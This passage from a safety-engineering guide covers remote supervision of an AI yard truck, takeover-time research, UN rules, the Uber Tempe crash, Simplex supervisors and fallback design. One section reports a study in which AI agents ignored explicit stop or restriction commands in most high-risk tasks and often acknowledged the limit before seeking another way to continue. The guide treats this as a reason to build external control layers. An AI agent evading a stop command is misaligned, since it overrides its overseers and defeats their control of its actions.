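At 8 m/s, a remote stop needs 8 × 3.5 + 8²/(2 × 4) = 36 metres, while an on-board stop needs 10.4 metres. If a person is 20 metres away, the truck can therefore stop in time on its own, but not if it relies on the remote operator.

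Now suppose the truck and the operator can first see a person at 30 metres. At 8 m/s, the truck covers 28 of those metres before the remote stop takes effect and hits the person at nearly full speed. Remote stopping prevents the collision only below about 6.9 m/s, the speed at which the stopping distance is 30 metres.

### Slow down, see further or stop on board

Stronger brakes would not help much. At 8 m/s, raising the braking rate from 4 to 6 metres per second squared shortens the stop by 2.7 metres. Cutting a third of a second from the delay would save the same distance. Even with perfect brakes, a remote stop at that speed would need 28 metres because of the delay.

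The team could keep the truck below 6.9 m/s, which would slow deliveries. It could also fit sensors and cameras that show a person at more than 36 metres. But no sensor on the truck can detect someone behind a parked trailer. If a person steps out from behind one 5 metres ahead, a remote stop works only up to 1.4 m/s, which is walking pace. An on-board stop works up to 5.2 m/s, or about 19 km/h, which is enough for the present speed limit but not for the proposed one.

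Moving the stop on board saves the most distance, but the on-board computer can stop only for people it detects. The operator is there largely for the people it misses, and in those cases the 3.5-second estimate is too short. If the same perception software also triggers the operator's alarm, a missed person sets off no alarm, and the operator has to notice them unaided while watching six trucks. A simple proximity sensor that can trigger the stop by itself would avoid this dependence on the perception software.

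For some hazards, no takeover is quick enough. If a worker is standing half a metre from a stationary truck and it accelerates towards them at 1 metre per second squared, it reaches them in one second. A lower speed limit makes no difference, because the truck has barely started to move. The brake controller has to keep the brakes from releasing.

### What researchers have measured in drivers

The human part of the truck's delay (alert, understanding and decision) adds up to 2.7 seconds, close to the average for car drivers. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from a request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The studies yielded 520 average times for different groups and conditions, ranging from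 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. That standard deviation measures the spread of the averages, so it is a poor guide to how much individual drivers differ.

Much of the variation comes from what the drivers were doing and how the car alerted them. Comparisons within the same study gave these average differences:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
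|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and without another task | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Plenty of time available, compared with little time | +1.35 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each rest on five studies or fewer.

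Average takeover times are hard to use in design because they depend on how much time drivers have. In one experiment, a countdown gave drivers 60 seconds' notice, and they took 19.8 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues explain that drivers who have time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. The average therefore doesn't show how long those drivers needed. In another experiment, drivers took 0.87 seconds, but they only had to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign. That result doesn't show how quickly a driver can make sense of a complicated scene.

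*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. This doesn't prove that haste caused the crashes, since drivers also react fastest in the most dangerous situations.

Both reviews found that alerts shorten takeover times and that drivers take longer when they have more time. Traffic lengthened takeovers in the data of Zhang and colleagues but shortened them in the other review. The findings on urgency also appear to conflict. Zhang and colleagues found faster takeovers in urgent situations, while the other review associates urgent requests with takeover times about 37 per cent longer. That review estimated the effect of available time separately, so "urgent" may mean something different there.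 Until someone resolves this, a designer should not rely on an urgent alarm to make people take over faster.

Most of these experiments put the driver in the driver's seat of a simulator, so someone watching six trucks remotely would probably need more than 2.7 seconds to take over.

### Why the average is the wrong number

If the team designs for the average delay of 3.5 seconds and lets the truck run at 6.9 m/s, any operator who is slower than average will stop it too late, which could happen in nearly half of all cases. The truck's fault tree assumed that the operator fails to stop it in only 1 case out of 100. To justify that figure, the team has to design for a delay that operators exceed in at most 1 case out of 100.

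Suppose that this delay is 7 seconds, twice the average. If a hazard is first seen at 30 metres, the highest safe speed falls to 4 m/s (14.4 km/h), since 4 × 7 + 4²/(2 × 4) = 30. This is slightly below the yard's current limit. The team set out to test a higher limit, but finds that even the current one is safe only if operators are quicker than their slowest 1 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues state that outliers determine the risk of a collision, and that their analysis cannot show how much time is safe. They found that groups with longer average takeover times also tended to vary more (a correlation of 0.82), so a high average suggests that some drivers will take much longer. But accidents may come from much rarer cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

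Published averages also tend to leave out the worst cases, because they exclude drivers who never responded. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part under several conditions, and practice makes people faster. Simulators may slow people down, because participants know they can't get hurt and have less reason to hurry. On balance, a team should probably expect its own slowest responses to be worse than the literature suggests. It can measure them by staging unannounced events during ordinary shifts and counting every missed response as a failure.

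### The transition demand in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 requires a car with an automated lane-keeping system to slow down and stop if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. These systems drive a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. The request is called a transition demand, and the stopping procedure is called a minimum-risk manoeuvre. The car normally has to wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, but it may start sooner after a severe failure. During the manoeuvre it should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

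When an event is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the system has to issue the demand early enough for the car to stop even if the driver never responds. At 60 km/h, the regulation's original top speed, the stopping-distance formula gives about 200 metres for 10 seconds of driving followed by gentle braking. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* records an amendment, in force since January 2023, that raised the top speed to 130 km/h. At that speed the car needs about 520 metres, which is probably beyond the range of its sensors, so it needs a map or some other advance information.

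Ten seconds seems a reasonable time to allow for a takeover. Earlier reviews cited by Zhang and colleagues judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and 10 seconds adequate. But a sudden obstacle leaves less time than that, so the system has to deal with it alone, including by emergency braking, until the driver takes over.

The regulation also requires the car's displays to stop showing films or other entertainment as soon as the demand begins. This has no effect on a phone in the driver's hand, even though holding a device was one of the things that slowed drivers most in the studies.

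### What the 2026 rules require

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. The rules consist of a global technical regulation and UN Regulation 185. The proposal for Regulation 185 covered buses and goods vehicles as well as cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

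The new rules distinguish between systems that need a "fallback user", who must take over on request, and systems that don't. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, explains that a system that needs a fallback user must check that the user is ready before it hands over control. If the user is absent or doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". According to draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, this should mean a full stop with the parking brake on, but the guidance doesn't specify how the vehicle gets there.

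Checking whether the driver is ready is better than just waiting 10 seconds, because it helps with the drivers who take longest to respond. A car that detects that its driver is asleep can start slowing down immediately. Checking whether the driver has understood the situation is harder, since people can look at the road without grasping why they need to take over.

The rules give much less detail on how much time is enough. The law firm Sidley notes that the draft technical regulation set no quantitative performance requirements. It required, for instance, that the system's driving not cause a collision. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) describes the central standard in the January draft as performance at least equal to that of "a competent and careful human driver".

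Regulators will instead rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use. Japan's representative explained this at a March meeting, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, and one fixed time is unlikely to work for both a city bus and a motorway lorry. But the manufacturer then chooses the delay in the stopping-distance formula and has to argue that it is long enough. An assessor should ask whether that delay is an average or comes from the slow end of the distribution.

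### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 70 km/h with an operator in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened from the car's data and cameras:

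| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drives towards the site at the speed limit set for it | Looks down to where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian about 107 metres away and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as "other", a vehicle or a bicycle | Is looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Is looking down |
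| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent, and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

The car's software took 4.4 of the available 5.6 seconds to determine that the pedestrian was in the car's path. Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement and treated her as a new object. It often predicted that she would stay where she was. Its design also didn't account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators for this.

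When the software recognised the danger, the car was at the very edge of the recoverable set. Full braking might just have stopped it in time, but the gentler braking that Uber allowed the software to use would not have. The recorded speeds imply that the car had about 22 metres left. With full braking, which the police put at 0.92 times the acceleration due to gravity on that road, it needed about 21 metres to stop, not counting the time for the brakes to build up. Uber had limited the software to 7 metres per second squared, which would have taken about 27 metres. It had also limited how quickly braking could increase, so reaching even that level would have taken 1.4 seconds.

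Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software was supposed to use that second to check the hazard while the operator took over, but the car did not alert the operator when the suppression began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, while the fastest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' data is 0.69 seconds. The software was also designed not to brake hard if braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h. By contrast, the draft global regulation of 2026 requires a system to aim to reduce the severity of a collision that it cannot avoid.

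NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The operator could have been expected to see the pedestrian once the car left a curve, 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before impact. NTSB calculated that braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time. It seems to have subtracted the car's full stopping time from the 3.9 seconds, which is cautious, because a braking car takes longer to cover the remaining distance than one at constant speed. The stopping-distance formula gives the operator about 2.7 seconds to start braking.

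Either figure is close to the 2.25 seconds that drivers took on average in the most urgent situations Zhang and colleagues studied. Uber required operators to keep their hands and feet close to the controls, which should have made them quicker. Even so, some attentive operators would probably have braked too late to stop completely, though braking would have reduced the speed of impact.

This operator was streaming a television programme and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber had reason to expect distraction. In the 11 months to February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, although it rarely checked the videos. About five months before the crash, it had also reduced the crew from two to one. An estimate of takeover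 time that assumed an attentive operator was therefore wrong for a group of operators Uber already knew about.

The Volvo had its own automatic braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving. The radars of the Volvo and Uber systems could interfere with each other, and the car's brake module could not prioritise one system over the other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. In 17 of them, its system avoided the collision without needing to stop the car, because slowing down gave the pedestrian time to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when a British research organisation recreated the crash on a test track, the standard car also either missed the dummy or hit it much more slowly.

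When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed all three things that the yard truck's designers can change. It cut the top speed to 40 km/h, which shortens the full-braking distance from about 21 metres to 7. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed, so it could recognise a crossing pedestrian sooner. Uber also removed the suppression and left Volvo's automatic braking switched on. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away from the road for several seconds.

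## Supervisors, fallbacks and safe states

A supervisor is a technical function or a person that checks, limits or overrides an AI's decisions. The Volvo braking system that Uber left switched on after the Tempe crash acted as one. A supervisor that overrides the AI also needs a fallback, such as a simpler controller, and the fallback needs a safe state to bring the system to. Before choosing any of these, designers should ask whether the system needs them.

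### The order of risk reduction

The three steps of risk reduction in IEC 61508 (inherently safe design, protective devices, information for users) differ in how much must work correctly when danger arises.

In the invented yard-truck example, a worker steps into the gap between truck and trailer to disconnect an air hose. If the team fits a coupling that disconnects the hose automatically, workers rarely need to enter the gap, so nobody has to keep the truck still for them. The key that locks the brakes is a protective device, which works only if the worker pulls it and the lock holds. A sign telling workers to radio the operator is information, which helps only if the worker reads it, the radio works and the operator responds correctly.

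Taking a command away from the AI can also count as inherently safe design. One of the truck's hazards is that the planner ends a stop that the operator started. The planner doesn't need to release the brakes in such cases, so the team can design the brake controller to accept a release only from the operator. This removes the hazard, whereas a monitor built to catch it could fail.

Supervisors belong to the second step. They are worth adding where the AI needs its authority to do the job, as the planner needs authority over steering and speed.

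### Three architectures for containing an AI

According to TR 5469, a design that tolerates an AI failure is better than one that relies only on improving the AI. TR 5469 describes three such designs, which engineers can use separately or together.

**Switching to a backup.** A monitor looks for signs of trouble and hands control to a simpler function without AI. This backup can be another controller or just a switch that cuts the power. The monitor can examine the AI's inputs, its outputs or its internal activity:

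- Input monitoring looks for situations unlike the training data. Simple limits on each input are unlikely to find the gaps. A picture of a worker carrying a ladder, for example, may have perfectly ordinary brightness and contrast.
- Output monitoring compares the AI's commands with a known boundary. It can catch a bad command whether the situation was familiar to the AI or not.
- Internal monitoring uses signals such as the model's confidence, which can be high when the model is wrong.

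Output monitoring is probably the best foundation for a safety argument, because it doesn't require anyone to know why the AI went wrong. The other two may give an earlier warning.

**Keeping the AI within limits.** The AI stays in charge, but a supervisor restricts what it can do. If the limits are too tight, the AI's behaviour merely copies the supervisor's, and the company gains nothing from using AI. Fixed limits also work poorly for moving machines, because a command to hold speed that is harmless when a person is 50 metres away can be deadly at 5 metres.

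Engineers can deal with this by using a barrier function, which measures how much safety margin is left. If h is the margin, a common rule is that every command must satisfy

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.1 and a margin of 10 metres, the truck may use up at most 1 metre of margin in the next time step, then 0.9 metres, and so on. It therefore has to approach the boundary more and more slowly.

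**Redundancy with diversity.** Several models do the same job and a voter compares their answers. If three models each err in 1 case in 100, independently of one another, a majority is wrong in only about 3 cases in 10,000. But three copies of the same model, given the same input, make the same errors, so voting doesn't catch them. TR 5469 therefore recommends making the versions differ, for example by using separate teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors or types of AI. It acknowledges that diversity is hard to measure. Separate teams may be less independent than they appear if they buy their images from the same supplier.

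### How a Simplex design works

The best-known switching design is Simplex, which engineers originally developed to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It is one form of run-time assurance, the practice of checking a controller while it operates and correcting it when necessary. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the method in a tutorial. For the yard truck, an invented version could work like this:

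1. **Monitor.** A proximity sensor that the learned perception software does not use measures the distance to the nearest object ten times a second. Conventional software combines this with the wheel speed.
2. **Switching rule.** Before passing on a command from the planner, the software works out where the truck would be after carrying it out. If the truck could still stop in time from there, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over.
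3. **Verified backup.** The brake controller, whose program engineers can check in full, applies the brakes.
4. **Return to normal.** The planner gets control back only after the truck has met a separate condition, such as 5 seconds with nothing within 10 metres.

The rule has to use the truck's predicted position at the next check. If the monitor checked only the present position, a single bad command could take the truck out of the backup's recoverable set before the next check.

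At the yard's present limit of 15 km/h, the truck needs about 3.4 metres for an on-board stop, and it can travel another 0.4 metres between two checks. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers about 2 metres in that time. The backup therefore has to take over while the person is still about 6 metres away.

Step 4 prevents rapid switching between the planner and the backup, which engineers call chatter. Without a separate release condition, the planner would regain control as soon as the truck was just inside the boundary and drive towards the person again, and control would return to the backup a moment later. Designs that keep the backup in control until a release condition is met are called latched. The condition can also be a person's approval, which suits cases where the cause of the switch needs investigating.

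The backup doesn't have to do the AI's job, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. The truck's backup can stop the truck but not deliver a trailer, which makes it simple enough to verify. Engineers also don't have to reverify the monitor and backup whenever they retrain the planner.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that designers who use run-time assurance still need some confidence in the main controller. A poor controller triggers the backup more often, and the backup can fail each time it is triggered.

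### A supervisor that has saved pilots

The most convincing evidence for run-time assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which supervises the pilots of F-16 fighter aircraft. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover immediately. When that path would come too close to the terrain on a digital map, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is sure to clear the ground.

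In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the aircraft fell from above 5,200 metres to below 2,400 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice warned the pilot, and the instructor in another aircraft radioed three times. At about the third call, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft without any action from the pilot, who was unconscious and could not respond to the warnings.

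The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It says that flying into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of those accidents, which would be nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths. The laboratory helped develop the system, so the 98 per cent is a developer's estimate. The individual rescues are stronger evidence, especially where the pilot was unconscious and could not have recovered the aircraft.

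According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, testing that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights, with no failures. If those recoveries were independent and typical, the failure rate is below about 1 in 550, with 95 per cent confidence. This rate covers only recoveries that began, and doesn't measure how often the system would fail to detect the ground.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that takes over gradually, tested on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. The software calculates a number between 0 and 1 based on how close the aircraft is to a limit. At 0 the pilot's command passes unchanged, at 1 a backup manoeuvre replaces it, and in between the software blends the two. The aircraft stayed within its limits on acceleration, altitude and location every time, even when the pilot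 deliberately tried to break them.

A hostile pilot is a useful stand-in for a faulty AI, because the supervisor doesn't depend on how the commands are generated. But a pilot can try only a limited number of maneuvers in five flights, and a learned controller may produce rapid or strange sequences of commands that no pilot would think of.

### Tests around learned controllers

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied a Simplex design to neural networks controlling two real machines. One was a pendulum balanced upright on a motor-driven arm. They calculated an index from its angles and speeds. The index was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup controller was certain to recover. The monitor switched to the backup at 1 and returned control to the network only below 0.1. When someone pushed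 the pendulum hard, the network began to lose the pendulum's balance, the backup restored it, and the network resumed control.

The monitor also switched if the network's command came late. Neural networks often run on computers with unpredictable delays, and a correct command can be useless if it arrives after the pendulum has fallen.

Nesti and colleagues left out the look-ahead step because the pendulum's computer had little time and capacity. They relied on their estimate of the recoverable region being cautious, and the omission never caused a problem in their experiments. They still advise other designers to account for the step.

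The second machine was a small rover that drove along a corridor. As it neared a wall or an obstacle, the supervisor limited it to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it. After a stop, a person had to acknowledge the event before the network could drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the supervisor issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The supervisor cut the speed where necessary, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without a collision.

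These machines are small and their tasks simple, so the results show that the mechanism works on real hardware but not how well it would protect people in traffic. Results from a simulation of delivery drones are less encouraging.

Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, studied a learned controller that keeps drones apart by changing their speed. They added errors to the drones' satellite-based position readings, choosing the errors that would best hide a danger. If each drone's reading can be off by 30 metres, for example, two drones that appear to be 150 metres apart may be only 90 metres apart.

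Zongo and Wei tried two remedies, both of which started by calculating the most dangerous situation consistent with the measurements. In the first, a supervisor used a barrier function to overrule the controller's speed commands, which produced a negligible improvement. In the second, the controller received the worst-case positions as input and chose its own commands, which reduced the number of drones passing within 100 metres of each other by 90 per cent.

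Information about the danger apparently did little to help the supervisor because its hand-written rule was worse at avoiding other drones than the learned controller was. The supervisor's performance depended critically on how the researchers had formulated that rule. It also had no verified backup comparable to the truck's brakes, since it could only slow down, hold speed or speed up. The result is therefore more a reason not to assume that adding a supervisor helps than evidence against Simplex. The successful remedy relies on the learned controller to respond well, so it offers no protection if that controller is at fault.

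### When the monitor has the same blind spots

A monitor that uses the same data as the AI may fail in the very cases where it is needed. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults, which are common in learned components. The same problem arises in nuclear control systems, where the main concern about simultaneous failures is a software fault shared by all identical copies, and the established defence is diversity of design, as *GURU* (2026) reports.

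The usual response is to give the monitor a different sensor and an easier task. The truck's proximity sensor only has to detect that something solid is nearby, not recognise a person.

Giving a monitor its own sensors helps, but designers have to check that the sensors really are separate. Nesti and colleagues gave their rover's monitor only distances from a laser scanner and no camera images, partly because images are less reliable for measuring distance. But the neural network steered by the same laser distances and used the camera only to recognise a sign at the end of the corridor, so a faulty scanner could have misled both the network and the monitor.

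An independent sensor also can't help with a hazard that nobody designed the monitor to detect. The truck's proximity sensor faces forwards, so it would miss a worker in the gap behind the cab. Such omissions are failures of the hazard analysis, and a second monitor built to the same specification would not correct them.

### False alarms and the off switch

People may switch off a supervisor that keeps interrupting them. Suppose the supervisor triggers one needless emergency stop a week on each of the six yard trucks and prevents one real collision a year. The staff would then see about 312 false alarms for every real one, and someone might understandably turn the sensitivity down.

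One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. The developers of this collision-avoidance system therefore made preventing collisions its third priority, after doing no harm and not interfering.

The developers also measured when a recovery would interfere with pilots. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers concluded that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying, or switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots trust the system.

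Waiting until the last moment is risky because any error in the map or the predicted path uses up part of those 1.5 seconds. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm they do. Lift designers can accept many false alarms to avoid trapping someone, because people can take the stairs if a door keeps reopening, but a single false alarm in combat may get a fighter pilot killed.

When the supervisor watches an AI instead of a pilot, the company is the one tempted to relax the limits, because it loses time and money with every needless stop. Even in their laboratory, Nesti and colleagues chose smaller safety distances at the rover's sides because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They could justify this by the network's low speed. A company should record any such justification and treat any change to the supervisor's limits as a change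 to a safety function.

### When the backup is safe only in some states

A manoeuvre that saves an aircraft in a dive could destroy it in other situations. Auto GCAS must not pull up during landing or while the aircraft is connected to a refuelling tanker. It must also stay inactive if the aircraft is too slow, its nose is at too steep an angle to the airflow, or a system it relies on has failed. Similarly, Cruise's car pulled over as its fallback, which was dangerous because a person was underneath it.

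The switching rule in Simplex is supposed to keep the system in states from which the backup works, and to hand over to the backup before the system leaves them. This works if the designers have described those states accurately. On a wet surface that halves the truck's braking rate, a stop from 15 km/h takes 5.6 metres instead of 3.4. A monitor that assumes a dry surface would switch too late, even though it followed its rule correctly.

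Some tasks also require the system to go where the rule forbids. Even at half a metre per second, the yard truck needs about a metre to be sure of stopping for someone walking towards it. Under a strict rule, it would stop a metre short of every loading dock. The team has to make an exception for docking, as the developers of Auto GCAS did for landing, but this removes the protection for anyone standing between the truck and the dock. A gate that keeps people out while a truck reverses would protect them, and adding one means returning to inherently safe design.

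Several supervisors can also conflict, for example when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and enter a no-fly zone at the same time. Hobbs and colleagues describe two solutions. A single integrated system can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Separate systems are easier to verify and update, but they need a way to decide which takes priority. One such design deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, even though this may let the aircraft cross the other boundary.

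### Choosing a safe state when stopping is dangerous

Ground vehicles and helicopters can come to rest in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its backup may fly it in circles at a safe height. A spacecraft's backup may move it to a safe orbit. A ventilator has to keep running, because a patient who depends on it can die within minutes if it stops.

Suppose a learned model adjusts the ventilator's pressure and rate. If the monitor rejects the model's commands, it seems better for the ventilator to sound an alarm and return to conventional settings that a clinician has approved for this patient than to hold the last settings. The model may have been raising the pressure wrongly for an hour, and holding the settings would preserve the error.

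| | Yard truck | Fixed-wing aircraft | Ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of simply stopping | Usually safe, but may block the fire lane | The aircraft falls | The patient gets no breaths |
| Better fallback | Leave the fire lane at walking pace, then stop | Circle at a safe height | Clinician's fixed settings, with an alarm |
| How long it stays safe | Until someone needs the space | Until fuel runs low | Until the patient's needs change |
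| Who can end it | Operator or yard worker | Pilot, on board or remote | Clinician |

Each of these fallbacks is safe only for a limited time, so the designer also has to ensure that someone who can end the fallback arrives before that time runs out.

The circumstances that trigger a fallback may also make it dangerous. Suppose a fire engine needs the yard's fire lane once in five years, and a stopped truck blocks the lane for half an hour. If the two events are independent, the chance that they coincide is about 1 in 88,000, which a team might well accept. But smoke can blind a truck's sensors, and a fire can cut the radio network. Either could make several trucks stop at once, just as the fire engine is on its way. For each fallback, the team should look for a single event that would both trigger it and make it dangerous.

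To leave the fire lane, the truck needs working steering and a way to follow a route without the learned software, such as a magnetic strip in the ground. If those also fail, the truck has to stop where it is and alert the yard manager, and someone at the truck needs a way to release the brakes and move it. Each fallback should need less equipment to work than the one before it, like the hand-squeezed breathing bag a hospital keeps beside a ventilator.

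### AI agents that must obey a stop command

An AI agent that writes code or handles files has no physical brakes, and the simplest way to stop it is often to tell it to stop. Hong and colleagues advise designers to treat a language model as an unreliable component because it may fail to follow instructions. A stop command is also an instruction, so the model may fail to follow it.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, tested agents on 900 high-risk tasks in which an explicit stop or restriction conflicted with the task. They counted an agent as failing to yield if it continued on the forbidden course. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed to yield at a rate of 0.63. Two kinds of added safeguards lowered the rate only to 0.58 and 0.59. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another way to continue.

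Models newer than GPT-5.2 may do better or worse. The researchers also chose difficult tasks, so the rates don't measure how often an agent ignores a stop in ordinary work. Designers can learn more from the small effect of the two safeguards. Both were skills added to the agent itself, and neither took away its ability to continue.

A stop should therefore not depend on the agent's cooperation. Li and colleagues propose a separate control layer that every tool action, such as sending a message or changing a file, must pass through first. The layer can block an action whatever the agent decides. The proposal resembles Simplex, with the agent in the planner's place, but they present it as a design target and have not tested it.

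A company could build such a stop for a coding agent by revoking the agent's passwords and access rights and shutting down its processes. The stop would also have to cover any helper agents and scheduled jobs the agent had already started. It should be latched, so that the agent can't resume just because a later message appears to allow it.

Even then, the company has to decide what state its systems should be in after the agent is stopped. An agent halted while moving customer records between two databases might leave some records in both and others in neither. Conventional database software can undo a half-finished change, so the control layer could require the agent to make its changes only in steps that such software can reverse. The layer has to intervene before the agent takes an action that cannot be undone, such as sending an email.

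## Testing that control works and judging the risk that remains

A test engineer presses the remote stop button of the hypothetical yard truck 50 times, and the truck stops every time. The button meets its requirement, but an operator who is watching six trucks may still press it too late to prevent harm. Engineers verify a control by checking it against its requirement, and they validate it by checking that it prevents harm in real use. The National Academies describe verification as checking whether engineers built the system correctly, and validation as checking whether they built the right system.

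Waymo's confirmation requests at dark traffic lights would probably have passed any verification test with one car and one remote operator, but they weren't validated under heavy load until the San Francisco power cut.

Clause 9 of ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers verification, which includes functional and non-functional testing of controllability, and validation, which includes retrospective validation. In software engineering generally, functional tests check what a system does, such as whether a stop command stops a truck, while non-functional tests check how well it does so, such as how quickly and under what load.

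The National Academies recommend that a separate team do this work and set its own requirements for test data. If the developers forgot that people crouch, a test set they specified themselves would probably leave out crouching people too.

### A test for each link

For the yard truck, the tests might look like this. All the limits are invented.

| What the team tests | How | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
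| Displayed state | Freeze one truck's video while the truck keeps moving | The screen marks the picture as out of date within half a second |
| Command response | Send stops at every permitted speed, on dry and wet ground, with and without a trailer | The truck stops within the distance calculated for that surface |
| Handover | Lose the confirmation message while control passes from the operator to a yard worker | One of them, and only one, holds the control points throughout |
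| Lost communications | Cut the radio on the road, at a dock and in the fire lane | The truck reaches the right fallback for each place, and someone beside it can release the brakes |
| Overload | Make all six trucks ask for help within ten seconds, one of them with a person ahead | The operator stops that truck within 7 seconds |
| Worst moment | Send a stop at every stage of a trip, including while the brakes are releasing | The truck reaches a safe state each time |

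To measure an operator's delay, testers need to know exactly when the problem began. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planned the failures of a simulated robot exploring a tunnel. They recorded when each operator intervened and where the operator sent the robot, then ran the simulation forward to see whether the intervention had helped. A yard team could use the same design to distinguish operators who act late from those who act promptly but wrongly. But the experiment allowed only one intervention per mission, so it can't show what happens when several robots need help.

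*Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote help for automated vehicles at road works, measures how operators perform when requests arrive in parallel. It also examines how many vehicles one person can manage and how switching between them affects performance. If six yard trucks request help at once and each request takes 20 seconds, including the switch, the sixth truck waits 100 seconds before the operator looks at it. The team should keep adding requests until operators begin to fail, because passing at the expected load doesn't show how much spare capacity they have.

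Nobody knows in advance the worst moment for a stop command to arrive. If a trip lasts ten minutes and the truck's software makes ten decisions a second, the command could arrive at any of 6,000 moments. Testers might try 50 of them in the yard and the rest in simulation. For an AI agent that moves customer records between databases, they could cut off its access after each step in turn and check whether every record is still intact.

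### What a run of successes can prove

The formula for the amount of test data also shows what a run of successful stops can prove. After n independent stops without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate p comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 stops without a failure, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that the truck fails less than once in 100 attempts. After 3,000 stops without a failure, the bound falls to 1 in 1,000. One failure among the 3,000 raises it to about 1 in 630.

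The same calculation works for hours of operation. ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in ten million hours at level C. If the team applied that figure to the whole truck, the trucks would have to run for 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. Six trucks running day and night would take about 570 years. A fleet of 600 would take less than six years, but the software would have to stay the same throughout. If the manufacturer retrained the planner every month, each version would run for about 440,000 hours, enough to show a rate of fewer than one dangerous failure in 146,000 hours if none occurred.

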